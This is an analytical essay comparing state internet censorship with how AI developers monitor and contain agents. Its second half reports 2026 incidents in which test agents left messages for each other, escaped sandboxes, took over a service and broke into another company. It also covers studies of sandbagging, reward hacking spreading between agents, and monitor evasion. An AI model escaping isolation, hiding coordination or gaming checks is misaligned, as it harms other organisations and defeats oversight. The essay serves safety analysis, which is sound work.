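OpenAI saw several warning signs before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
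| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the same activity in a test; on-call staff advise that stopping the test isn't necessary |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and take it offline |
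| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain Internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without yet knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |

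More than seven weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery that the agents had attacked another company. People had seen both the messages and the Internet access in that period, so detection wasn't the main problem. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents replaced them in about a day.

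The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, because the company wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says in its technical report that those safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement after the event, and METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned remedies. OpenAI clearly relied heavily on isolation in a test where it had relaxed other protections, so there was less to stop the agents when isolation failed.

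An allowlist should make monitoring easier, so having one is a poor reason not to monitor. A monitor on the open Internet has to define normal behaviour across countless sites and programs, whereas normal use of a service that supplies software is narrow. An agent has little legitimate reason to leave notes on such a service, so a simple check for them could have a very low false positive rate. Iran also inspected the traffic that its June 2025 allowlist let through.

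### Making the list hold

A developer has more ways to close such leaks than a censor does. Iran couldn't give every citizen a separate copy of GitHub, but a developer can give each agent, or each small group of agents, its own copy of a software service and stop agents from writing to it. This uses more computing resources and makes the system harder to maintain, but it removes the route between agents without requiring a monitor to spot a hidden message, which may be impossible if the message is disguised well enough.

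Approving specific actions instead of whole services helps. "May download these packages" is a much narrower permission than "may use the package server". After the July incident, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting Internet access further. But narrower permissions will also break more legitimate tasks. If a task needs ten permissions and the developer has a 95 percent chance of anticipating each one, the task has a 60 percent chance of working, the same as the app with ten destinations.

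Agents therefore need an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. Russian businesses wanted to know how to apply for the white list and when they would get an answer. An agent could similarly ask for a missing file or permission, or stop and say that the task is impossible. For this to work, the developer mustn't score an honest report in training as just another failure. The developer should also limit each exception to one agent and one task. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the software service, which made it harder to restrict one without restricting the others. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July.

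The developer also has to check that the sandbox is actually isolated. During Iran's 2026 shutdowns, public routing data made the country look connected while the gateway was discarding almost all its traffic. After each shutdown, scans appeared to show 3.6 times as many Iranian computers as before, but most of the extra ones were false replies from equipment at the gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka discovered this only by comparing several kinds of measurement. The opposite can also happen, as it did at OpenAI, where a sandbox set to "no Internet access" could still reach the Internet. The developer can test for this by trying to reach the Internet from inside the sandbox, and by looking at outgoing traffic from a point that the agents can't alter.

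Once agents get outside, the developer depends on other people to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. But the developer has a version of the last resort that Hakami described. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and it later locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. OpenAI lost time and research by doing this, but far less than a country loses by switching off its electricity, so a developer can take these steps much earlier than OpenAI did.

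## Who has been winning, and by what measure?

Iran's blackout of January 2026 cut off almost the whole country, but thousands of people still got online by satellite. Whether the censor won depends on the measure, which could be whether a determined person can get through, how many ordinary people do, what each side spends, or whether the censor achieves its political aim.

Which side is winning can depend on the measure. If 5 million people in a country of 100 million get past the censor, its blocking is clearly imperfect, but the other 95 percent of the population still sees only what the government permits.

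### Ownership, openness and cost

Tan and Sherr (2014) argue in *Censorship Resistance as a Side-Effect* that the censor has a structural advantage because it owns the network. Evaders must send their traffic through equipment that the censor controls and can reprogram at any time. Batke and Edelson likewise attribute much of China's success to physical access in *The Future of the Locknet*. The state directly or indirectly controls the equipment that carries traffic within mainland China, and it has kept the number of connections to the outside world fairly small.

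The optimistic view that censors will lose goes back to the Internet's early years, when President Bill Clinton compared controlling it to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". The usual argument is that a country that does business online can't block every encrypted connection, because the collateral damage to its economy would be too great.

Tan and Sherr's remedy relies on this argument. They want a communication platform that people would adopt for its speed, security and durability, and that would resist censorship as a side effect. Their model is HTTPS, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic. It hides what people read, though its designers weren't trying to defeat censors, and it is now so common that censors rarely block it outright.

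China has limited such side effects by acting early. An extension to HTTPS called ESNI also hid the name of the website. Before ESNI had spread widely, the authorities blocked all traffic that used it, so the block did little collateral damage. Batke and Edelson expect China to treat ESNI's successor the same way.

Tschantz and Fifield think the outcome depends on costs and priorities, which differ from one censor to another. In the model that Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship*, propose, the censor picks whichever action it expects to cost less. Let p be the probability that a connection is forbidden, M the cost of missing a forbidden connection and W the cost of blocking an innocent one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the censor should block when

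p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (M + W). A censor that loses 19 times as much from a wrongful block as from a miss should block only when it is more than 95 percent sure. If the two errors cost the same, it should block at anything above 50 percent.

In the model, the censor also spends resources on measuring traffic, storing the results and programming each new test. Reusing a test it has already programmed takes fewer resources. China's 2021 detector fits this well, since Batke and Edelson describe it as an older technique that the censors applied to a new target.

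Tschantz and colleagues don't estimate any of these costs, because little is known about censors' budgets, and they leave the evader's costs for later work. This makes the theory hard to test, since almost any decision to block looks sensible if the censor's costs are unknown. Fifield cites an estimate that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries in 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in lost output, or about $30 million each. Those governments may have judged the benefits to be greater, but Fifield also accepts that censors can act impetuously and do themselves more harm than good.

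### China's airports

The best recent evidence on whether people can get past censorship comes from China's underground market in paid proxy services, known as airports. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026), Habib, Wu and colleagues surveyed users, searched for airports' websites and bought subscriptions to 35 of them.

A subscription resembles a mobile data plan. The customer finds an airport through a search engine, a friend or a Telegram channel, registers on its website and pays, usually through Alipay or WeChat Pay. The customer then gets a link, which a standard proxy app uses to fetch a list of several dozen servers.

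Most circumvention tools connect the user directly to a proxy abroad, but airports generally use two servers. The customer connects to an entry server, which was in mainland China in 92 percent of cases. An exit server in Hong Kong, the United States, Japan or elsewhere then contacts the foreign website. Operators reportedly join the two with private international lines, which China's big telecom companies sell to businesses and which bypass the firewall. Habib and colleagues could observe only the two ends, so they couldn't confirm this, but the speeds they measured are consistent with it. If the censor blocks an exit server, the operator can replace it without the customer changing anything.

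| Feature of the market | What Habib and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Websites selling subscriptions | At least 3,431 |
| Operators | Several hundred, by informal estimates |
| Typical spending by people who use only airports | $2.80 a month |
| Median download speed | 132 megabits per second, against 64 without an airport |
| Median speed in the slowest hour | 72 megabits per second, against 7 without an airport |

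The measured speeds slightly overstate the airports' performance, because the researchers tested the faster-responding servers that users tend to choose. Still, paying customers often had a better connection to the outside world than people who followed the censorship rules.

Individual airports often disappear. The researchers measured all 35 in spring 2025, and in late August they tested 15 that still worked. They also tried eight well-known circumvention tools. The firewall had blocked five of these, including Psiphon, Tor's Android app and three large commercial VPNs (services that send all of a user's traffic through their own servers).

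If only those 15 had survived, an airport would have had a 43 percent chance of lasting the roughly five months. At that rate, if airports failed independently, someone with three subscriptions would have had an 81 percent chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.57³), and someone with five would have had a 94 percent chance. Five would cost $14 a month at the typical price. The true odds may be worse because failures can be linked. Two open-source packages run 95 percent of the websites that sell subscriptions, so a flaw in one could affect hundreds of airports at once.

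People who run their own servers may do even better. Fifield notes that a proxy can escape the censor's notice if only a few people share it. Batke and Edelson report that the firewall blocked only three of 63 test servers in the 2020 study of how it probed Shadowsocks, although some of the others may have been running software that resisted probing.

Evaders have been winning by this first measure. A determined person with a little money or technical skill can usually get past the censorship, except during near-total shutdowns like Iran's.

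### Why most people don't bother

Habib and colleagues surveyed 1,667 people recruited through circumvention communities, and more than half used airports. This figure shows what active evaders prefer, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese people evade the firewall.

*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) argues that censorship can work very well even when it is easy to get around. Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) compares it to a tax, because the Great Firewall makes foreign information take more time, money and trouble to get. People who badly want the information still get it, and everyone else reads something easier to reach. Roberts calls this kind of censorship "porous" and thinks it suits the government better than a perfect barrier would.

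Threats work only if people notice them, which is a drawback for the censor. Roberts compared pairs of similar social media posts by similar users, where censors had removed only one post in each pair. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship. A slow or missing web page attracts less attention, since many people assume something is wrong with their computer.

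*Censored* reports on a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. Sixty percent had ever used the Internet, and 52 percent of those users (about 31 percent of everyone surveyed) knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Only 5 percent of everyone surveyed had ever got past it, or roughly one in six of those who knew they could. The others who knew mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

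Some respondents may have hidden illegal use, but figures from Twitter are consistent with the survey. In 2014, about 1.7 percent of Internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was available, posted on it each day, compared with 0.2 percent in mainland China, where it was blocked. Some of that gap must have other causes, such as the popularity of the Chinese service Weibo.

Roberts also finds that this kind of censorship can fail when it suddenly interrupts people's habits. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China abruptly blocked Instagram. Fewer people in mainland China used it afterwards, but the block apparently prompted millions of VPN downloads. Many of the new VPN users wanted pictures of pop stars but soon moved on to banned political sites, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

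Russians did have the habit, because they could use most foreign apps freely until the war in Ukraine. In March 2026 the five most popular VPNs had 9.2 million downloads from Google's app store, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). The regulator has restricted hundreds of VPNs, so some of those downloads came from people replacing one that had stopped working. But Antipov's *VPN как коммунальный платёж* (2026) reports that Russians share access with relatives, whom a count of downloads would miss. It also found that people keep more VPNs as the blocking gets harsher. In a survey described in CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026), only 10 percent said they would give up their VPNs.

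The Russian government has also tried to make VPNs inconvenient to use. Since April, banks, government offices and big online shops have turned away online visitors who have a VPN switched on. An interior designer in Moscow told Reuters that she still spends her days switching VPNs on and off and keeps a second phone for the state-backed messenger MAX, though she finds it a nuisance.

China's censor was well ahead at the last good count of how many ordinary people get past it, but that count is more than ten years old, and commercial proxy services known as "airports" have made evasion easier since. Russia's censor is doing much worse by the same measure. Both results fit Roberts's theory, since China mostly blocked foreign services before its citizens came to depend on them.

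### What each side pays

Russia's budget for the next three years includes nearly 60 billion roubles for filtering traffic, a record, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). That is roughly 140 roubles per resident per year. Much of the system dates from a 2019 law that made every telecom operator install filtering equipment controlled by the regulator. Russia passed the law after it tried and failed to block Telegram.

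A government can also buy a ready-made censorship system. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of code, work logs and internal messages leaked from Geedge Networks and MESA Lab, two organisations behind the Great Firewall's technology. It was the largest leak of such material so far. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is often called the father of the Great Firewall. The documents show that the company sold filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

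Geedge can program a test once and spread the expense over several countries. A small state can then get some of China's methods without China's expertise, and what a vendor learns from blocking a tool in one country could help it elsewhere. Circumvention developers also share their work, by publishing code that anyone can use. But a vendor's documents are better evidence of what it sells than of how well the product works, and MESA's notes suggest that merged connections defeat much of its detection.

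The equipment budget leaves out what censorship costs everyone else. Roberts cites a survey in which 71 percent of American companies in China said blocked websites hurt their business. Traffic to Wildberries, Russia's equivalent of Amazon, fell 10 percent when sites began blocking VPN users.

Developers of free circumvention tools often rely on grants and volunteers. Batke and Edelson quote one provider as saying that the work "doesn't pay one cent". Airports avoid this problem by charging users. If 10 million people paid $2.80 a month, together they would spend about $336 million a year, and few would find the fee a burden.

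Nobody has reliable totals for what either side spends, so there is no clear winner by that measure, but both can evidently afford to continue. In the cost model, evaders' best hope was to make blocking too expensive, and so far neither China nor Russia has found it too expensive.

### Whether the censor gets what it wants

Batke and Edelson argue that the Chinese Communist Party treats control of information as a condition of its survival. It accepts a good deal of economic damage to keep that control, because a stronger economy would be of little use if it lost power. It also accepts that some forbidden material will get through. The firewall's designers aimed for blocking that was "good enough" and judged traffic by probability.

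Leaks in a firewall can even help the censor. Roberts found that people who got past the firewall were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than those who didn't. The firewall separates these sceptics from the wider public, whose support they would need to have much political effect. A small group is also easier to watch and threaten.

An airport can defeat the firewall while leaving part of the government's political censorship in place. Habib and colleagues tested 368 websites through 15 airports and found that 13 airports blocked at least one site. Twelve airports blocked sites linked to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked news outlets. Operators may do this to attract less police attention, though some seem to share the government's views. Many customers mainly want Netflix and ChatGPT and may not mind the blocking.

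The evidence shows that most people had little contact with the information the party wanted to keep from them, which was at least the immediate aim of censorship. This doesn't prove that censorship keeps the party in power, because the party also relies on police, propaganda and economic growth, and nobody can observe the same country without censorship.

Russia's results are more mixed. In the Levada Center's August 2026 poll, one person in five said Internet restrictions had made life seriously harder. The state pollster's approval rating for President Putin fell from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April. Many observers attributed part of the fall to the restrictions, though rising prices and the war were also likely causes. In April Putin told lawmakers that focusing only on bans was "counterproductive". But Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections*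 (2026) reports that ten VPN services noticed tighter blocking in a single week after September's vote. The government seems to have seen the anger as something to manage around an election rather than a reason to stop.

As far as outsiders can tell, China's government has largely got what it wanted from censorship. Russia's government has kept control of politics but has made people resent the censorship itself, which Roberts would consider a mistake.

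### What has kept evaders going

Outside money paid for much of the research. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge support from the US State Department and the Open Technology Fund, which finances circumvention tools, and Fifield thanks the same fund. A cut in American funding could therefore harm some free tools more than a new filter would. China's commercial proxy services, known as "airports", show that a market can replace grants, at least where people can pay and think the service is worth the price.

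Evaders also need engineers whom the censor can't silence. The Chinese programmer who created Shadowsocks left the project under police pressure, but the code was public and others kept developing it. In the airports Habib and colleagues joined, more than half of the servers still used the Shadowsocks protocol. Operators inside China have less protection. A Chinese court sentenced one man who had made more than 500,000 yuan running VPN servers.

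Almost every tool depends on somebody outside the censor's territory. Airports have moved their customers' first connection into China, but they still need exit servers abroad. The censor's advantage of ownership, which Tan and Sherr describe, stops at the border and can be incomplete even inside it. Fifield describes 2006 research showing that computers could defeat one of the Great Firewall's methods just by ignoring the forged packets it sent.

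Having many servers and operators also helps circumvention systems survive. Tor never had more than a few thousand secret bridges at once, despite public appeals for more, and the small number made them easier for China's censor to collect. Airports aren't especially well hidden, and the authorities regularly shut them down, but the open-source software makes it easy to start new ones. Habib and colleagues attribute the market's resilience more to this supply of operators than to any technical design.

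Finally, evaders could fail and try again. Ordinary users in China rarely face punishment for trying to reach a blocked site, so they usually lose only some time or a few dollars when a connection fails. They keep a spare subscription to a circumvention service for when this happens.

### When one success is enough

For someone guarding against a single serious act, such as the theft of a state secret or an attack by an AI agent, the most important measure is whether one determined evader can get through. Censors have done worst on this measure because friction stops people who don't much care about getting through, but not those who are determined.

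Fifield points out that even a broken tool works for its first few users, which also favours this evader. A tool that fails after attracting 10,000 users disappoints its makers, but it would still have served someone who needed it once.

Under the cost model, such a watcher's priorities are far from an ordinary censor's. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the watcher should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 percent. It would then block a great deal of innocent activity and come close to permitting only what it had approved in advance.

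Repeated attempts make the watcher's task harder still. If the watcher stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an evader who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). China's censor can tolerate that because a single leaked article does little damage.

The evader's odds fall if the watcher can recognise a failed attempt and stop the evader for good. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of exposing the evader. An evader who keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed will succeed only about 9 percent of the time (1/11). Most censors have given up this advantage by letting ordinary users retry as often as they like. A watcher who wants to use it has to tell failed attempts from innocent mistakes, and a careful evader would choose attempts that look like mistakes.

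## Where does the comparison with AI agents hold, and where does it break?

A censor and an AI developer both search for a few disguised cases among many innocent ones, so both face the same arithmetic of false alarms and can benefit from a second test. But their positions differ in at least eight ways, which determine how far the rest of the censorship record applies to AI agents.

| Difference | In censorship | With AI agents | Favours |
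|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the machine | The censor runs the network but not the user's computer | The developer runs the model and chooses its tools | Watcher |
| Access to reasoning | The censor can't read users' plans | The developer can often read what the model writes as it works | Watcher |
| Correction | Nobody can recall a tool that people have copied | The developer can rerun, retrain or withdraw the model | Watcher |
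| Outside help | Engineers abroad repair blocked tools | An agent has no engineers working for it | Watcher |
| Relative ability | Both sides employ skilled people | The agent may be more capable than its monitor | Evader |
| Coordination | Users have to find a tool and agree to use it | Copies of one model share habits without meeting | Evader |
| Value of the suspect | A proxy is worth nothing to the censor | The agent does work that the developer wants | Evader |
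| Tolerance for misses | A few leaks do little damage | One act may do irreversible harm | Evader |

### Control of the machine

A developer can keep a full record of what its agents do and search it long afterwards. Anthropic searched about 141,000 session records for cases where a Claude model might have reached the Internet during a security test, and found three break-ins. In August 2026, while gathering more records to share with METR, it found a fourth, which had happened in January. Few censors could go back seven months to inspect traffic they had let through. But the break-in went unnoticed for seven months because nobody had looked at the right records.

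A developer may also monitor less than it thinks. In March, OpenAI said its system covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported METR's estimate that the system could monitor only about 75 to 94 percent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Both figures may be right, since they describe different traffic at different times. If 1,000 bad sessions were spread evenly over the traffic in METR's estimate, even a perfect monitor would miss 60 to 250 of them.

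Gaps in monitoring can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's blog post, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another case, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

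The developer's records are also useful only if they are accurate. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. He argues that if an agent might be an adversary, developers should treat everything it produces as untrusted and protect their recording systems as critical security infrastructure. Censors rarely have this problem because ordinary users have no access to the firewall's logs, whereas an agent working inside the company may have much more access to the systems that record it.

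### Reading the reasoning

No censor has access to anything like a model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues studied how much access to the chain of thought helps OpenAI's monitors. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't process French.

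Under the definition, the written reasoning only has to reveal what the watcher is looking for, even if it isn't a complete or faithful account of the model's internal computation.

To score a monitor, researchers have to know the right answer. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test to get it.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in a model's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, they give a model cybersecurity questions, and in some runs they add that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject. Suppose it answers 80 percent correctly without the warning and 60 percent with it. The warning must have caused the drop, so a good monitor should find signs of deliberate failure in about a fifth of the warned runs. A single wrong answer doesn't show deliberate failure, because the model may have made an honest mistake. For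 every run, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the warning, so the monitor has to judge from the model's output alone.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few known theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of these methods, and the researchers check whether the monitor can find that method in the model's reasoning.

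In an outcome test, the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program still passes every check, the model must have tampered with something. The monitor then has to find evidence that the model decided to tamper.

The score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of positive cases recognised) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

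Guan and colleagues chose this score over F1, a common measure that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99 percent of good cases and 99 percent of bad ones. If half the cases are bad, its F1 is 0.99. If only 1 in 100 is bad, half of its flags are false and its F1 falls to 0.66, although the monitor hasn't changed. The product of the two accuracy rates is 0.98 in both situations, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

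For the same reason, the score can't show whether a monitor is practical. A monitor that catches 90 percent of bad cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones scores 0.81, as does one that catches 81 percent and clears every innocent case. On 10 million innocent sessions, the first raises a million false alarms and the second raises none. Guan and colleagues say their monitors often cleared nearly all the innocent cases, so the score mostly reflects the share of bad cases caught. But "nearly all" is too imprecise to tell whether a monitor is practical when innocent sessions vastly outnumber bad ones.

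GPT-5 Thinking got middling results as a monitor when it was given only the agent's actions and final answers. It did much better when given only the reasoning, and generally did best when given everything. Most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning usually made them easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor had only actions or very short reasoning.

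A developer can therefore make an agent easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was much easier to monitor. They call the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The smaller model also needed more computing power overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning behind its answers also made monitoring easier.

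This advantage could disappear. Developers may reward shorter reasoning to save money, larger models may need to write less down, and new designs may not write out their reasoning at all. Training can also accidentally put pressure on the reasoning. A heading in Mowshowitz's commentary describes Anthropic exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, had not materially reduced monitorability in the largest models they tested. Their tests also detected models they had deliberately trained to write obscure reasoning. This is good evidence that a developer could notice that kind of decline in monitorability. It is weaker evidence about later models, since the study used GPT-5 as its monitor and predates GPT-6 Astra.

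### Correcting the model

A censor can pressure a programmer to stop work, as China did with the creator of Shadowsocks, but it can't recall the copies of the software that people already have. An AI developer that keeps its model on its own computers can replay a session, change or slow the model's training, or stop running the model. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026.

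Retraining helps only if the developer can tell whether it worked. This is harder for a developer than for a censor, who knows when a proxy is blocked. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to know whether training improved the model or taught it to do well on the tests.

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. A developer can remove a flaw that an agent inserted into a program, if someone finds it in time, but can't take back a secret that the agent has sent out.

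### Who improves the evader?

When the Great Firewall blocks a circumvention tool, engineers elsewhere fix it. An agent whose action fails has no outside engineers to do this, so it has to find another way within the session or get help from other agents, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

AI developers constantly improve their models' planning and programming. These improvements would also help a model that tried to evade monitoring, though that isn't the developers' aim. It is as if the Great Firewall's budget also funded Tor's development. Developers can use the same improvements in their monitors, so the outcome depends on whether the improvements help agents or monitors more.

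Early tests that METR reported in January 2026 suggest that the more capable an agent is relative to its monitor, the more likely the agent is to evade it. This is a particular problem for a company's newest model, because the company has no stronger model to monitor it with. A second copy of the model would be equally capable, but it might share the first copy's blind spots or be untrustworthy itself.

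Guan and colleagues found that a weaker monitor did better when it could use more computing power on each case, and that it improved more when it could also read the agent's reasoning. So a developer can make up for some of the difference in ability between monitor and agent, at least while its models still reason in readable language.

### When one agent copies another

People have to learn about a circumvention tool before they can use it, and a censor can interfere by blocking websites and arresting sellers. Copies of one AI model already share any habits they learned in training, and they can also pick up new ones from each other's work.

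Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested whether reward hacking spreads between agents in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without really doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

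A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a group. Of 256 agents, about five would cheat at a rate of 2 percent, but about 113 would if every agent had a cheating neighbour and the 44 percent rate held.

The failure of rejection also suggests that a monitor may not stop a cheat from spreading just by blocking it. Other agents may still copy the attempt if they can read it, so the developer would also have to remove it from the agents' shared records.

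Limiting how many agents see each cheat should help keep cheating from spreading. Suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a 40 percent chance of copying it. If three new agents see each cheat, it leads to 1.2 more on average and cheating spreads, but if only two see it, it leads to 0.8 and cheating dies out. A developer can set this limit by deciding which agents see each other's work, whereas a censor can't choose who its citizens are friends with.

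Vaid's results don't show agents forming a secret plan, because an agent can copy a visible shortcut without any hidden message. The evidence that copies could coordinate secretly without having agreed on a method is still preliminary. Similarity between copies can also help the developer, since if many misbehave in the same way, finding one provides a pattern to search for in the other records. But if a monitor misses the first copy's misbehavior, it may miss the same behavior in all the others for the same reason.

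### Work the developer wants done

A censor has no use for the proxies it blocks, although blocking them can harm innocent traffic nearby. But the AI agent a developer suspects may also be its most useful one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

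The more research a company's agents do, the more it loses by pausing them. Losing a week of research could also mean losing its lead to a rival. Overblocking hurts a censor's economy too, but the censor's officials don't depend on suspected proxies to do their own jobs.

China's censor can also accept an occasional miss, but a developer may not be able to if a single act could be catastrophic.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

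Anthropic's August report tries to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that the company wouldn't approve of. The commentator's blog post on the report notes that it raised this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic makes several claims in support of that rating:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Harm from the misalignment it already knows about should be low.
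- Severe misalignment that is present in most situations, and that the company has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations.

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards if severe, unnoticed misalignment is present in most situations, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to limit catastrophic harm. This case most resembles a determined evader facing a censor, so Anthropic relies mainly on the models lacking either the ability or the inclination to cause harm.

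In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

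Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 5 percent chance that it can act covertly well enough to do great harm, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards then fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.1 percent. If a later model is certain to be capable of such covert action, the risk rises to 2 percent, twenty times as high, even though neither its training nor the safeguards have become worse. Halving the chance that the safeguards fail would only reduce the risk to 1 percent.

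These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR's reason for agreeing matters. A rating that depends on limited ability may not last beyond the next model. Anthropic's report lists some of this among its limitations, saying that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that these could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes a review by Claude, but that review can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

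METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's feedback led to only minor changes, none of them to their conclusions.

### What if agents aren't adversaries?

An obvious objection to the comparison is that Tor users behind a firewall are trying to evade the censor, while most misbehaving agents aren't trying to evade anyone. OpenAI's monitor mostly found overeagerness. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without Internet access, but a setup mistake meant the connection was real.

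Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three break-ins the company found and the AISI incident to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. None of these requires a wish to escape oversight. A developer that treats every incident as a deliberate attempt to evade oversight might look for concealed behavior when it should be checking its network settings, and would probably also interrupt a lot of honest work.

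The objection applies to most of the incidents so far, and better set-up and training would probably have prevented many of them. But an agent doesn't need to be hostile to get around a restriction that keeps it from getting a good score. To a monitor, this can look much like deliberate evasion. Training can also favour behaviour that a monitor misses, even if the model never intends to hide it.

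A monitor's success against careless agents is weak evidence that it will catch careful ones. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, carelessly in 990 of them and while hiding what they are doing in the other ten. The monitor catches 95 percent of the careless cases but only 20 percent of the hidden ones. Its overall detection rate is 94 percent, yet it misses eight of the ten hidden cases, which may matter most.

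Censorship has a similar split, since friction stops most people but not the determined few. But determined evaders of censorship are common enough to study, while a developer may not meet a determined agent until the stakes are high. The developer should therefore expect most alarms to come from mistakes and respond accordingly, but still test its monitors against agents that are trying to hide.

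### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can't yet tell how well any company's monitoring would work against such an agent. Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers could still publish a few figures about the monitoring itself.

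| Figure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of all agent activity that the monitor reads, for each model and type of use |
| Staged attacks flagged | The share of realistic test attacks that the monitor marks as suspicious |
| Staged attacks reviewed | The share that reach a person after any later filters |
| Staged attacks recognised | The share of reviewed attacks that the reviewer treats as serious |
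| Delay | The time from the harmful action to a person's review, and to the moment it stops |

Publishing only one of these rates could be misleading, because the developer responds to an attack only if no stage misses it. Suppose the monitor covers 85 percent of activity and flags 90 percent of the attacks it reads. Later filters pass on 80 percent of those, and reviewers recognise 75 percent of what reaches them. Multiplying the four rates gives 46 percent, so the developer would respond to fewer than half of the attacks. Early in 2026, Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged staged attacks but not how often those attacks reached a reviewer.

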